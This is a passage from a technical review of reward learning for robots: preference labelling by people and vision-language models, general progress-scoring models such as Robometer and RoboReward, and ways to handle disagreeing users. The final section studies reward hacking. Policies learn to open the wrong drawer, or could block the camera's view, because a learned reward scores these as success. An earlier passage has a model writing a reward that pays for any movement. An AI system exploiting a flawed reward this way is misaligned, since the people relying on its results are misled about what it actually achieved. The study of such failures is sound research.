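The target was an error below 0.02, so only the second robot learned the posture. The standard method takes both clips from one policy, so they tend to show similar behaviour. DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after each reward update and compares it with earlier ones. A second network learns which pairs the labeller can tell apart, and the new policy earns a bonus for behaviour that is easy to distinguish from that of earlier policies.

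By the earlier rule, the standard method's 1,000 queries produced the equivalent of about 30 perfect labels, and DAPPER's produced about 370. Besides improving the labels, fresh policies and the bonus make the robot explore more widely, and DAPPER needed fewer queries than the standard method even when a simulated labeller could distinguish every pair.

The people's 80% and GPT-5's 61.9% don't show that people are better judges, because they judged different pairs. The people's pairs came from 25 policies that the researchers had trained to hold particular heights and tilts, and the researchers selected the pairs to cover a wide range of differences. GPT-5's pairs came from whatever the robots were doing during training. People also watched video. A fair comparison would give GPT-5 the same 105 pairs, but Kadokawa and colleagues don't report one.

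## Can one reward model trained on robot video score any task?

Even when a model supplies the comparison labels, each new task needs its own reward network. Reward code is harder to use outside simulation, because a real robot has to measure the object positions that a simulator provides. A tracking system can lose a cube when the gripper covers it, and a crumpled towel has no single position to track. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that most rewards built with language models assume access to this kind of privileged information.

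A real robot usually has a camera and an instruction. Several groups have therefore tried to build one model that takes a video and an instruction and returns a progress score, which estimates how complete the task is at each frame. Ideally, the model would need only a new instruction to score a new task.

### Asking a general model for the score

The simplest approach is to show a general VLM the video and ask how far the robot has got. But VLMs tend to rate the robot as succeeding whether or not it is. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, with a task instruction to unfold it. The model wrote a short program that used the amount of pixel change between frames as the reward, so the robot would have earned points for any movement.

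GVL, the method in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2025), shuffles the frames before prompting a vision-language model (VLM) to estimate how complete the task is in each one, so the model can't just give each successive frame a higher score. TOPReward (2026) prompts a VLM with the whole video to judge whether the task is completed, and uses the probability of the answer "True" as the score. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which Gemini 3, for example, doesn't provide.

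GVL also introduced value-order correlation, a popular test that measures how closely the predicted scores follow the order of the frames in an expert's video. The test is easy to run on a large scale, and the GVL paper covers more than 300 tasks. But a model that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect score, and its predictions would rise just as steadily during a failed attempt. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that tests on successful demonstrations alone can't distinguish real progress from elapsed time.

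### Making failures out of successes

Training on robot videos has a similar problem, because most public ones show successful demonstrations. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, turned some of these into failures in two ways. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the robot finished. Language models wrote the new instructions and discarded examples whose scores didn't fit a written scale, from 1 for no relevant change to 5 for a perfect result.

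The researchers added videos from RoboArena, a project in which people score real robots' attempts, and fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 examples. They chose a five-point scale after experiments in simulation. Policies trained faster with learned progress scores than with a learned success-or-failure reward, and five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale.

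RoboReward's benchmark has 2,831 videos, and a person checked every label. Its larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest average error of 22 models at 0.67 points, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. The Qwen model it was built on had an error of 0.89 without the robot training. Accuracy varied a lot between video sources. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one and 1.37 on another.

The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, shows what the artificial failures contributed. These are its average errors in points:

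| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| No robot training | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Successful demonstrations and RoboArena | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus shortened videos | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Training without artificial failures made the model worse than it was before training, probably because it learned to give a score of 5 to almost everything outside RoboArena. Only the full mixture beat the original model on the whole benchmark, but the benchmark contains artificial failures made by the same process as the ones used in training. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, training on artificial failures made almost no difference.

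In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) sampled 11 evenly spaced frames from each video in 24 datasets and labelled them by elapsed time, from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. They trained three versions of Qwen3-VL on these labels. One estimates progress, one judges whether the task is finished, and one picks which of two frames is closer to the goal.

Training reduced the average error in the model's progress estimates from 0.378 to 0.302. If the test frames are spread as evenly as the training frames, a model that always output 0.5 would do better, with an error of about 0.27. A constant score would be useless as a reward, so the error is a poor measure of whether the model can help a robot learn. The version that classifies whether a task is complete hardly improved, from 69.2% to 69.4% accuracy.

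*TrustRoboReward*, the method that edits scores to match comparisons, gets both the scores and the comparisons from GPT-5 mini and uses them to train a smaller model. Before editing, the scores contradicted the comparisons in about 20% of pairs. Suppose four attempts, ranked from worst to best by the comparisons, have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5. The method averages the two out-of-order scores to 2.5 and rounds both up to 3. The scores then no longer contradict the ranking, but the two middle attempts tie even though GPT-5 mini preferred one of them. The trained model scored 78.0% on a benchmark of scoring and comparison tasks, almost the same as GPT-5 mini, while RoboReward's smaller model scored about 68%.

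### Robometer's three training signals

Robometer is also based on Qwen3-VL, in the version with 4 billion parameters. Its training data contains over a million attempts from 21 robot platforms, along with videos of people. The model learns from three signals:

- **Progress:** in a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t gets the label t/T.
- **Success:** the last frame of a successful demonstration gets a 1 and all earlier frames get a 0.
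- **Preference:** given one instruction and two videos, the model predicts which video carries out the instruction better.

The progress labels don't work for an ordinary failed attempt, because nobody has recorded how far along the robot was at each moment. A comparison only requires knowing which attempt went better, and software can often work that out without asking anyone. For the instruction "open the drawer", it can do this in three ways:

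1. It pairs a successful demonstration with a failed attempt at the same task. The demonstration wins.
2. It pairs a video of a drawer opening with a video of a different task, such as folding a towel. The drawer video wins, and every frame of the towel video gets a progress label of 0.
3. It plays a demonstration forwards to frame 6 and then backwards to frame 3, so the drawer seems to open and partly close again. The normal video wins, and the progress labels fall during the reversed part.

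*SPUR*, an earlier method, also built preferences from mismatched and rewound videos. Robometer gives both videos in a pair the same number of frames, so the model can't judge them by length.

Rewound videos and changed instructions don't cover every kind of failure. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that a dropped object doesn't retrace its path as it would in a rewound video. Changing the instruction teaches the model to tell tasks apart, but a real robot often makes the subtler mistake of performing the right task with the wrong destination.

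### How much comes from pretraining, and how much from robot data?

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested Robometer on new videos from three institutions, none of which appeared in the training data of any model they compared. They had a known order for attempts at the same task, from failed to partly successful to successful, and checked whether each model's final scores gave the same order. Their measure was Kendall's tau:

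τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Suppose a failed attempt scores 0.2, a partly successful one 0.7 and a successful one 0.6. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is not, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0. A reward that only measures elapsed time would do badly on this measure, because it gives a failure the same final score as a success of the same length.

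| Model | τ | Pairs in the right order, if none tie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, prompted with GVL | 0.19 | 60% |
| Network without a pretrained VLM, trained on all the robot data | 0.01 | 51% |
| Robometer, progress labels without preferences | 0.31 | 66% |
| Robometer, preferences added but no failed attempts | 0.54 | 77% |
| Robometer, failed attempts added | 0.64 | 82% |

The network without a pretrained VLM was trained on the same million attempts as the full Robometer but ranked new videos no better than chance, so robot data alone was evidently not enough. This network was also much smaller, with 500 million parameters, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining.

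Prior knowledge wasn't enough either, at least with the models and prompts of the time. GPT-5 mini reached only 0.19, but it had a different underlying model from Robometer as well as no robot training. TOPReward, a somewhat closer comparison because it used a larger version of Robometer's base model, reached 0.13.

The last three rows use the same base model, so they show the effect of the training signals more clearly. Adding preferences raised τ from 0.31 to 0.54 without any failed attempts in the data, so the gain must have come from learning to compare videos the researchers already had. Adding real failures raised τ by another 0.10. Failures helped more in a similar experiment in simulation, where they raised τ from 0.74 to 0.92.

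These experiments also confirm the problem with value-order correlation. Robometer scored 0.93 on this measure with progress labels alone and 0.94 in its full version, even though the full version was twice as good by the ranking measure.

Robometer also scored higher than RoboReward's model of the same size, 0.55 to 0.50, when both were trained on RoboReward's data. Part of that small gap may come from RoboReward's five-point scale, which produces more ties, and a tied pair adds nothing to τ. Robometer's score rose to 0.64 with its own training data.

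### Training real robots with the scores

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer to improve π0, a general robot policy pretrained on demonstrations. The reinforcement learning algorithm steered π0 without changing its weights, so the robot didn't start from random movements. Robometer supplied the rewards and determined when an attempt counted as successful. On a single-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes, compared with 55% with RoboReward, which often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

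On a two-stage task, a general VLM divided the instruction into stages and Robometer determined when to move to the next one. Success rose from 20% to 70%, but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 test attempts, and the difference between 14 successes and 4 is much harder to attribute to luck than the first comparison, 17 against 11, which could be partly luck. People still had to put the objects back between attempts.

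Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues compared their larger RoboReward model with a person who judged each attempt a success or a failure:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward came fairly close to the person on the drawer task but not on the monkey task. The person gave only a yes or no at the end of each attempt, so their advantage came from more accurate judgements rather than more detailed ones.

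Wu and colleagues tested several reward models on the same set of simulated tasks. The starting policy succeeded 55.6% of the time. Training with their own progress model raised this to 58.9% and training with Robometer raised it to 57.4%, while RoboReward and TOPReward lowered it to 53.4% and 51.1%. Training with the simulator's reward reached 60.7%, so there was little room for improvement. Each reward was used to train only one policy, so the order of the top two reward models could easily change.

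On real robots, Wu and colleagues used the scores to choose which of a robot's attempts it should imitate. Success rose on all four tasks, by 12 to 80 percentage points. Choosing attempts with the original Qwen3-VL was less reliable. Success at pulling a tissue from a box was slightly higher than with their model, at 95% against 88%, but success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%.

### General models have caught up

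Memmel and colleagues returned to prompting in November 2026, with newer models and a different procedure called D&A. The procedure first lists the objects in the scene. The VLM then describes what the robot does without seeing the instruction, so it can't assume that the robot is doing as instructed. In a separate call, the model receives the instruction and the description, states what success would look like, and scores eight frames against that standard.

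On Robometer's set of unseen scenes, this procedure gave a τ of 0.734 with Gemini 4 Argon and 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra. Both models beat Robometer's 0.64 without extra training on robot data. Much of the improvement seems to come from the models themselves. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 0.486 when simply asked for scores and 0.626 with the full procedure. Hiding the instruction without first listing the objects lowered its τ to 0.343, because the descriptions left out things that mattered.

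D&A also worked as a reward for training a real robot. The task was to put the fruit in the bowl, but the starting policy kept picking up an ice cream cone instead and succeeded only 10% of the time. After about 90 minutes of training with D&A, it succeeded every time. With TOPReward, which rewarded both objects, the success rate after training was 5%. However, D&A needs the whole video before it can score any part of it, and calls to a large model are slow and cost money. Robometer can score each frame as it arrives, so it can stop an attempt as soon as the task is done. Memmel and colleagues also expect D&A to have trouble with rewards that depend on exact distances, which are hard to describe.

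*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) bears more directly on whether robot training still helps. Chen fine-tuned a general model with 27 billion parameters on 52,598 robot attempts. The resulting model takes an instruction and ten frames, plus final images from any other cameras, and returns the probability that the robot succeeded. Chen evaluated it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure.

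| Model | Familiar robot | Unseen labs and robots |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 0.993 | 0.890 |
| The same model before robot training | 0.979 | 0.900 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.987 | 0.862 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.978 | 0.861 |
| Robometer | 0.777 | 0.818 |

Fine-tuning helped on a robot in the training data, but not on unseen labs and robots, where the small difference from the original model could be chance. The comparison with the other models is less fair because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 received only four frames. Robometer received the full video, but it is designed to score progress and not just the outcome. Chen hasn't yet tested RoboJev as a reward for training a policy.

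Robot data is still useful despite these results. RoboJev judges an attempt in about a quarter of a second on one GPU and costs roughly 19 cents per thousand judgements, which is useful for a lab that runs one type of robot all day. But for an unfamiliar scene, a strong general model with a good prompt is now at least as sensible a starting point as a specialised one.

### Ranking attempts is easier than scoring moments

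Most of these tests check the score at the end of an attempt, but reinforcement learning may also use the scores along the way, which are less reliable. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots, including cases where the robot moved without achieving anything or undid something it had achieved. The best models' final scores were good enough for choosing between whole attempts. Scores within an attempt matched how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the state of the task. A robot that drops a cup near the end may therefore keep most of its reward, and a policy can learn to exploit such scoring errors.

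None of the 27 models flagged videos in which the camera had missed the decisive moment. People have trouble judging such videos too, but they can say when they are unsure. The person who labelled 200 community videos for RoboJev's tests marked 65 as unclear.

The right score sometimes depends on context that isn't obvious from the video. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tested progress models on tasks like this and found large errors even when the models had the full history of the attempt. Supplying the relevant context cut those errors by 77% to 82%. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* addresses another difficulty, very small visual differences, by fine-tuning a model on pairs of successes and failures from the same policy, which are closer to the cases it will have to judge.

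### Human work, shared across tasks

Robometer needs no new human comparisons, but people contributed to almost every part of its data. They controlled robots to record demonstrations, wrote instructions and sorted attempts into successes and failures. Some of the data also includes progress scores people gave while evaluating policies. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues looked at ten attempts from each data source to find where the task ended, because operators often kept recording after the robot had finished. A person had to check every label in RoboReward's benchmark, and experts corrected the few TrustRoboReward comparisons that formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

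Prompted models such as those in D&A avoid the robot-specific part of this work. They still need an instruction, and the policies they improve had already learned from human demonstrations.

A demonstration in Robometer's data can help the model score other tasks on other robots, so a new task may need only an instruction, a suitable camera view and someone to reset the scene. In older preference learning, fifteen thousand comparisons for pressing a button trained a reward network for that task alone.

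The benefit of this sharing depends on how closely the new setting resembles the old ones. On RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections, Robometer scored a τ of only 0.44 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the dataset's roughly 11,000 attempts raised it to 0.80. The original Qwen3-VL reached only 0.10 after the same fine-tuning, so the shared data helped a great deal, but Robometer still needed examples from the new setting.

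## How much does human preference data still add?

Reward models trained on robot video mostly measure whether a robot has done its task. People who live or work with the robot may also care how it does the task, which is harder to infer from an instruction. To measure what human preferences add, an experiment should compare human labels alone, a language model's prior knowledge alone, and the two together. In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL) comes closest to this design. Yu and colleagues put the preferences into the language model's prompt, and the model uses them to write better reward code, so there is no reward network to train.

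### Forty-nine comparisons

The loop works as follows:

1. A language model reads the task description and the environment code and writes six reward functions. The software keeps asking until all six run.
2. The software trains a policy on each reward and makes a video of each policy.
3. A person picks the best video and the worst.
4. The model receives the code behind both videos and a record of how each term in the reward changed during training. It also receives the training records of earlier winners and a description of what changed from each winner to the next.
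5. The model writes six new rewards, building on the good example. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

Picking the best of six videos takes five pairwise comparisons, and picking the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and the final choice takes four more, for a total of 49.

These comparisons carry very little information. There are 30 ways to choose a best and a worst video from six, so each round provides at most log2(30), or about 4.9 bits. Only the first four rounds can influence later rewards, so the model receives less than 20 bits about what the person wants. By the earlier estimate, even identifying which of 20 quantities matter, and in which direction, takes about 32 bits, so ICPL can work only if the model already contains most of the information needed to specify the reward.

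Picking the worst video accounts for 20 of the 49 comparisons and may not be worth the effort. In a test with simulated feedback, Yu and colleagues removed the bad example from the prompt, along with the training records of earlier winners and the descriptions of changes. Scores barely changed on the two tasks discussed below, but the score for opening a cabinet fell by half.

The main burden on the person is waiting, because six policies have to train between one set of choices and the next. Each experiment Yu and colleagues ran with a volunteer therefore took two to three days.

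### Two tasks, four conditions

In the ShadowHand task, a simulated hand turns an object to one target orientation after another, and the score counts consecutive successes. In the Ant task, a four-legged robot runs forward as fast as it can, and the score measures its forward progress. Yu and colleagues report these results:

| Condition | ShadowHand | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE with 15,000 labels | 0.25 | 8.54 |
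| Model-written rewards, no feedback | 9.48 | 9.35 |
| ICPL with real human feedback | 10.74 | 11.14 |
| ICPL with simulated feedback | 13.23 | 12.04 |

PEBBLE's labels come from a scripted teacher. In the second condition, GPT-4 writes 30 rewards, as many as in a full ICPL run, but gets no feedback. The simulated feedback in the last row is based on the task metric, so it always identifies the true best and worst.

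On ShadowHand, replacing PEBBLE's labels with prior knowledge raised the score by 9.23, and adding real feedback raised it by a further 1.26. Prior knowledge accounted for 88% of the total gain. More labels probably wouldn't have helped PEBBLE, which had already scored 0.26 with only 49 labels.

On Ant, prior knowledge added 0.81 and real feedback added 1.79, so feedback accounted for 69% of the gain. This split depends heavily on the baseline. With 1,500 labels, PEBBLE scored 9.36 on Ant, which was better than its score with 15,000 labels and level with GPT-4 without feedback, so prior knowledge adds nothing against that baseline. A reward network can evidently learn from labels to reward running forward. Turning an object in the hand may be harder to learn this way because an untrained hand rarely does anything close to it, so the clips people compare contain few useful differences.

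Real feedback did worse than simulated feedback on both tasks, perhaps partly because people misjudge videos. Yu and colleagues describe a volunteer choosing the fastest of six running humanoids. The volunteer correctly rejected two robots that were mostly spinning and two that were slow. But the remaining two ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer chose the one with a true score of 4.52 over the one with 5.94. In the fourth round, the volunteer again chose the second-best policy. The chosen policy's score still rose from 4.52 to 6.98 over the five rounds.

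### The best of many runs

In the table, each reward's score is the highest value that the task metric reached during training, and each condition's score is the best of five repeats. In the condition without feedback, the best of the 30 rewards in each repeat was also selected using the true metric. With real feedback, the volunteer selected it by eye.

The comparison leaves out part of what people contribute, because a user without a metric would still have to choose among the 30 rewards. The six humanoids in the first round scored 2.75 on average, so even the volunteer's mistaken choice was much better than a random one.

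Reporting the best of five repeats also favours methods with erratic results. On Ant, the standard deviation was 2.35 without feedback and 0.37 with real feedback. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. That would put the mean at roughly 6.6 without feedback and 10.7 with it, a much larger gap than the one in the table. This crude estimate suggests that feedback made good results more reliable as well as slightly better.

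Some of the improvement in the experiments with volunteers may come from a newer model rather than from human feedback. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o in those experiments and an older GPT-4 in the ones with simulated feedback. They report the same no-feedback scores in both comparisons, so those scores probably come from the older model.

Only five volunteers took part in the experiments on the five standard tasks. Real feedback raised the score by 13% to 55% on three of the tasks and by only about 1% on the other two. The 55% came from a quadcopter that hovered 0.018 units from its target instead of 0.041. That difference is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.3 between repeats. Without the quadcopter, the average improvement falls from about 18% to under 9%.

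The volunteers didn't work on the benchmark's other four tasks, where human preferences are of little use. The model could already write a working reward for three of them without feedback. On the fourth, people couldn't tell from a video whether a robot dog was following its commands.

A reliable metric can also replace the volunteers. Yu and colleagues ran *Eureka*, which uses the metric to choose and revise rewards, with the same number of rewards per round. It scored 11.53 on ShadowHand and 10.86 on Ant, about the same as with real feedback. Newer models write better first drafts of rewards, so feedback would probably add less on tasks like these today. However, they tested only the two older models.

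### A jump that looks human

Preferences matter more when nobody has a good metric. Yu and colleagues asked for a simulated humanoid that jumps like a real person. Most commonly, the humanoid lifted one leg and then pushed off with the other. This counts as a jump if the test is leaving the ground, but the rewards that produced this motion improved little in later rounds.

In the first round, the volunteer rejected this behaviour and chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never left the ground. The volunteer could see that this failed attempt was closer to a human jump than a successful one. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped. A metric based on height would have discarded the early attempt that led to this jump.

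Twenty other volunteers then compared the result with a jump trained without feedback, and 17 preferred the one trained with feedback. The comparison was a hard test of feedback because GPT-4o had five runs of 36 rewards each without it, and a volunteer had picked the best video. The vote therefore measures what feedback adds beyond letting a person choose from a large batch. Chance would rarely produce a 17 to 3 vote, but all 20 people judged the same two videos, so the vote doesn't measure how often the method would produce a better jump. The judges were mostly graduate students in their twenties.

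*Eureka* includes a similar trial with a running humanoid, in which a person wrote comments in everyday language instead of choosing videos. These comments replaced the automatic training summary, and GPT-4 wrote just one new reward per round. Twenty students uninvolved in the research then watched this robot and the best one from the ordinary search, in random order. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, which ran more slowly but more steadily.

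Neither study tried replacing the person with a model. This would be easy to test for the jump. A VLM could pick the best and worst videos in each round, and people could then compare the final robot trained on its choices with the one trained on the volunteer's. People should make that comparison rather than a second model, because the goal is to look natural to people.

### Gestures people like

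Gestures have no obvious correct answer either, since several movements can suit the same sentence. *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Salim and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 250 people to improve the gestures of Pepper, a humanoid social robot. GPT-4.1 wrote code that moved Pepper's joints while the robot spoke each of 50 phrases, such as greetings and apologies. In each of five rounds, a new group of 50 people rated videos from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity, and could add comments.

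After each round except the last, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to favour the higher-rated gesture in each pair, and added a summary of the ratings and comments to its prompt. They used no separate reward function, because the preferences changed the model that wrote the movements.

All three ratings rose significantly between the first and last rounds. The relevance rating for gestures of encouragement, for example, rose from 2.00 to 2.78. Expressiveness improved less, by at most 0.32 for any type of phrase. Even after 4,000 evaluations, only about half of the ratings in the final round were above 3.

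The feedback in the prompt had the largest effect, and fine-tuning mainly helped with relevance and fluidity. Because of comments about unnecessary arm movements, the model almost stopped using the arms in the second round. When the researchers removed the feedback from the prompt in the last round, the fine-tuned model used the same four or five gestures for everything. People rated one gesture at a time, so their scores didn't measure variety, although people would soon tire of a robot that kept repeating itself. Lee and colleagues didn't test a model as the rater.

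### Preferences in people's own words

Suppose one robot puts a cup on a table quickly but with a bang, while another takes twice as long and sets it down gently. Someone who picks the second robot may care about noise, breakages or the cup's final position, and a single comparison doesn't show which. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name the qualities they care about, such as speed or carefulness, and compare attempts on each one separately.

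The reward model takes an attempt and the name of a quality, and returns a reward for that quality. Torne and colleagues then train a policy that takes all the qualities into account. On four real and two simulated multi-step tasks, their method did 38 percentage points better than methods that used only success labels or overall comparisons.

MAPL, the walking-robot method in which GPT-5-mini compares attempts, also uses a separate judgement for each criterion, but its researchers chose the three criteria in advance. Here the people giving feedback supply the criteria as well as the comparisons. The criteria may be the more valuable contribution, because a model can't compare attempts on carefulness unless someone thinks to ask about it.

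Sometimes a person can express a preference by saying what should change. *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, 2026) uses pretrained models to interpret such remarks and turn them into multi-stage reward code. If the person changes their mind during the interaction, the system adapts the reward. Across 116 preferences, the robot succeeded 87% of the time on average, and human satisfaction was 86%. The person still has to supply the preference, even though the language model writes all of the reward code.

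### When users disagree

Another difficulty is that people want different things. Suppose 20 of 30 users want a walking robot to keep a steady posture, while the other 10 want it to save energy. A single reward model trained on everyone's labels will mostly learn to reward steady posture, and the minority's labels will look like mistakes. Training a separate model for each user avoids this but leaves each model with very few labels.

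Kim and colleagues take a middle course and learn one reward for each group of similar users. Their method, PREC, first trains a network on everyone's robot recordings, without labels, to predict how the robot's state will change at the next step. This gives all the reward models a common description of movement. The software then alternates between two steps:

1. It assigns each user to the reward model that best explains their labels.
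2. It retrains each reward model, mainly on the labels of its own users. Everyone else's labels get a small weight, so that a group with few members doesn't overfit.

The 30 scripted users each rated 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. Kim and colleagues then measured how well the trained robots suited each user's preferences. With accurate labels, dividing the users into three or five groups gave better results on all four simulated robots than using a single shared reward or 30 separate ones. This was true for both the average user and the least satisfied 30%. The advantage mostly remained when the researchers changed 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human error.

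Having only a few groups also makes safety checks more manageable. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered exoskeletons, which need software validation and clinical evaluation in the United States. A manufacturer might be able to do this for five policies, but hardly for one per customer.

The researchers chose the scripted users' preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how real people differ. It also didn't test whether a language model could substitute for the users. A language model may well predict that some people value comfort and others speed, but it needs some information about the person using the robot to identify which kind they are. Once the groups exist, this needn't take many labels, because choosing one of five groups requires only about 2.3 bits of information.

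### Asking why

A reward model can learn the wrong preference from correct comparisons. Suppose a person wants a robot to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube is always red in the training videos. The model can match every label by favouring red. Collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help, because they fit a preference for red as well as they fit a preference for size.

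Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A network turns each attempt into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model turns the reason into a list of the same length, ψ. The method then separates out the part of φ that points in the direction of the reason:

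φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

In two dimensions, if φ is (3, 4) and ψ is (1, 0), the part that matches the reason is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). During training, the reward from the matching part has to account for the person's choice. In the stricter version of the method, a penalty also pushes the reward from the remainder to be equal for both attempts. This makes it harder for the reward model to fit the choice using colour, which the reason doesn't mention.

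Hwang and colleagues tested this by swapping the colours after training. Of the reward models that learned two tasks from images, the one trained without reasons chose the right attempt at picking up a cube only 17% of the time, far worse than guessing, so it had learned to follow colour. The one trained with reasons was right 71% of the time. Training on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, raised accuracy to 53% without reasons and 96% with them.

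People wouldn't have to explain every choice. In a version that used object measurements instead of images, accuracy on the same task was 82% when every pair had a reason and 78% when only a quarter did. A reward model trained on that task alone, without reasons, reached 54%.

Every experiment was in simulation, and programs produced all the choices and reasons, so the reasons were more reliable than people's explanations are likely to be. Hwang and colleagues didn't test whether a language model could supply the reasons, but one could easily have done so in the cube tasks, because the instruction already told the robot to handle the larger cube. The reason therefore added no information about the goal, but it helped because the training method used it to rule out colour. A person's reason would be harder to replace if the instruction were only to pick up a cube and the person preferred the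 larger one for their own purposes.

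## How does a reward learned without human labels go wrong?

A reward model that favours red cubes when it should favour larger ones looks accurate as long as the larger cube is always red. Training a policy can expose errors like this even if nobody changes the scene, because the policy changes which behaviour the reward model scores. Suppose a reward model is 99% accurate on 1,000 recorded attempts, and its ten errors all count an attempt as a success when the gripper is only blocking the camera's view of a closed drawer. A policy in training then gets as much reward for blocking the view as for opening the drawer, and blocking the view is easier, so by the end of training the reward model may be wrong about most of what the robot does.

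### Opening the wrong drawer

Developers usually check whether a learned reward separates successes from failures and whether the success rate rises during training. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward can pass both checks while teaching the robot to act on the wrong object.

In their main experiment, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A success leaves the middle drawer at least 54 mm open. In a wrong-object failure, the arm fails at this and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, and over 512 test attempts it succeeded 17.2% of the time and made a wrong-object failure 14.1% of the time. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts. These are the average changes in percentage points:

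| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Drawer opening measured by the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with re-rendered frames | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Training with rewards from Robometer or RoboReward, which both learned from large collections of robot video, nearly doubled the rate of wrong-object failures. Using the simulator's own measurement as the reward raised success without a clear rise in these failures, so the task and the training algorithm didn't cause the increase. Robometer's published training recipe, which also uses the model to decide when an attempt has succeeded, did no better. In a related drawer experiment, its success detector accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes.

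The effect carried over to a physical Franka arm. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on it without further training, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's measurement. The 14.2-point difference between the two training methods is imprecise, but its range of about 4 to 25 points excludes zero.

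### Why success and failure rose together

Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61. The remaining attempts, in which the arm mostly achieved little, averaged about 0.18. Opening the wrong drawer therefore scored almost as well as success and far better than what the robot usually did.

The usual accuracy test hides this problem. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong object, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was high because 352 of the 424 failures were easy to distinguish from successes.

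Many training methods penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The best policy under such a penalty has a simple form:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(r / λ)

Here r is the attempt's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score for its type. The formula then multiplies the share of successes by 3.60, wrong-object failures by 3.39 and other failures by 1.43. After rescaling so that the shares add up to 100%, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. The real training runs with Robometer ended at about 27% successes and 25% wrong-object failures.

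With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average for the attempts it competes with, so choosing the wrong drawer can become more common even if the reward model ranks it below choosing the right one. As the penalty weakens, the highest scores matter more, and success can fall. Luo and colleagues saw this in a more restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that the policy turns into movements. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 while successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that would at least alert a developer.

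Robometer recognised the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. When the researchers rescored the same videos with the instruction "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 against 0.60. With "pick up the cup", every type of attempt scored below 0.02.

### Predicting the failure and removing it

Because the rule depends only on the starting policy's attempts, a developer can apply it before training. The developer runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes and scores the videos. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The prediction was right in all nine studies that Luo and colleagues ran, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

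The most convincing test used a second task, in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so a wrong stack took the place of a correct one. When the decoy was nearly the same red, Robometer scored stacks higher if the cube came from one of the two positions, whether it was the correct cube or the decoy. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase when the near-red decoy was in that position, but not in two other arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

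This test detects only failures that somebody has thought to label. A policy may also develop behaviour later in training that did not appear in its first few hundred attempts.

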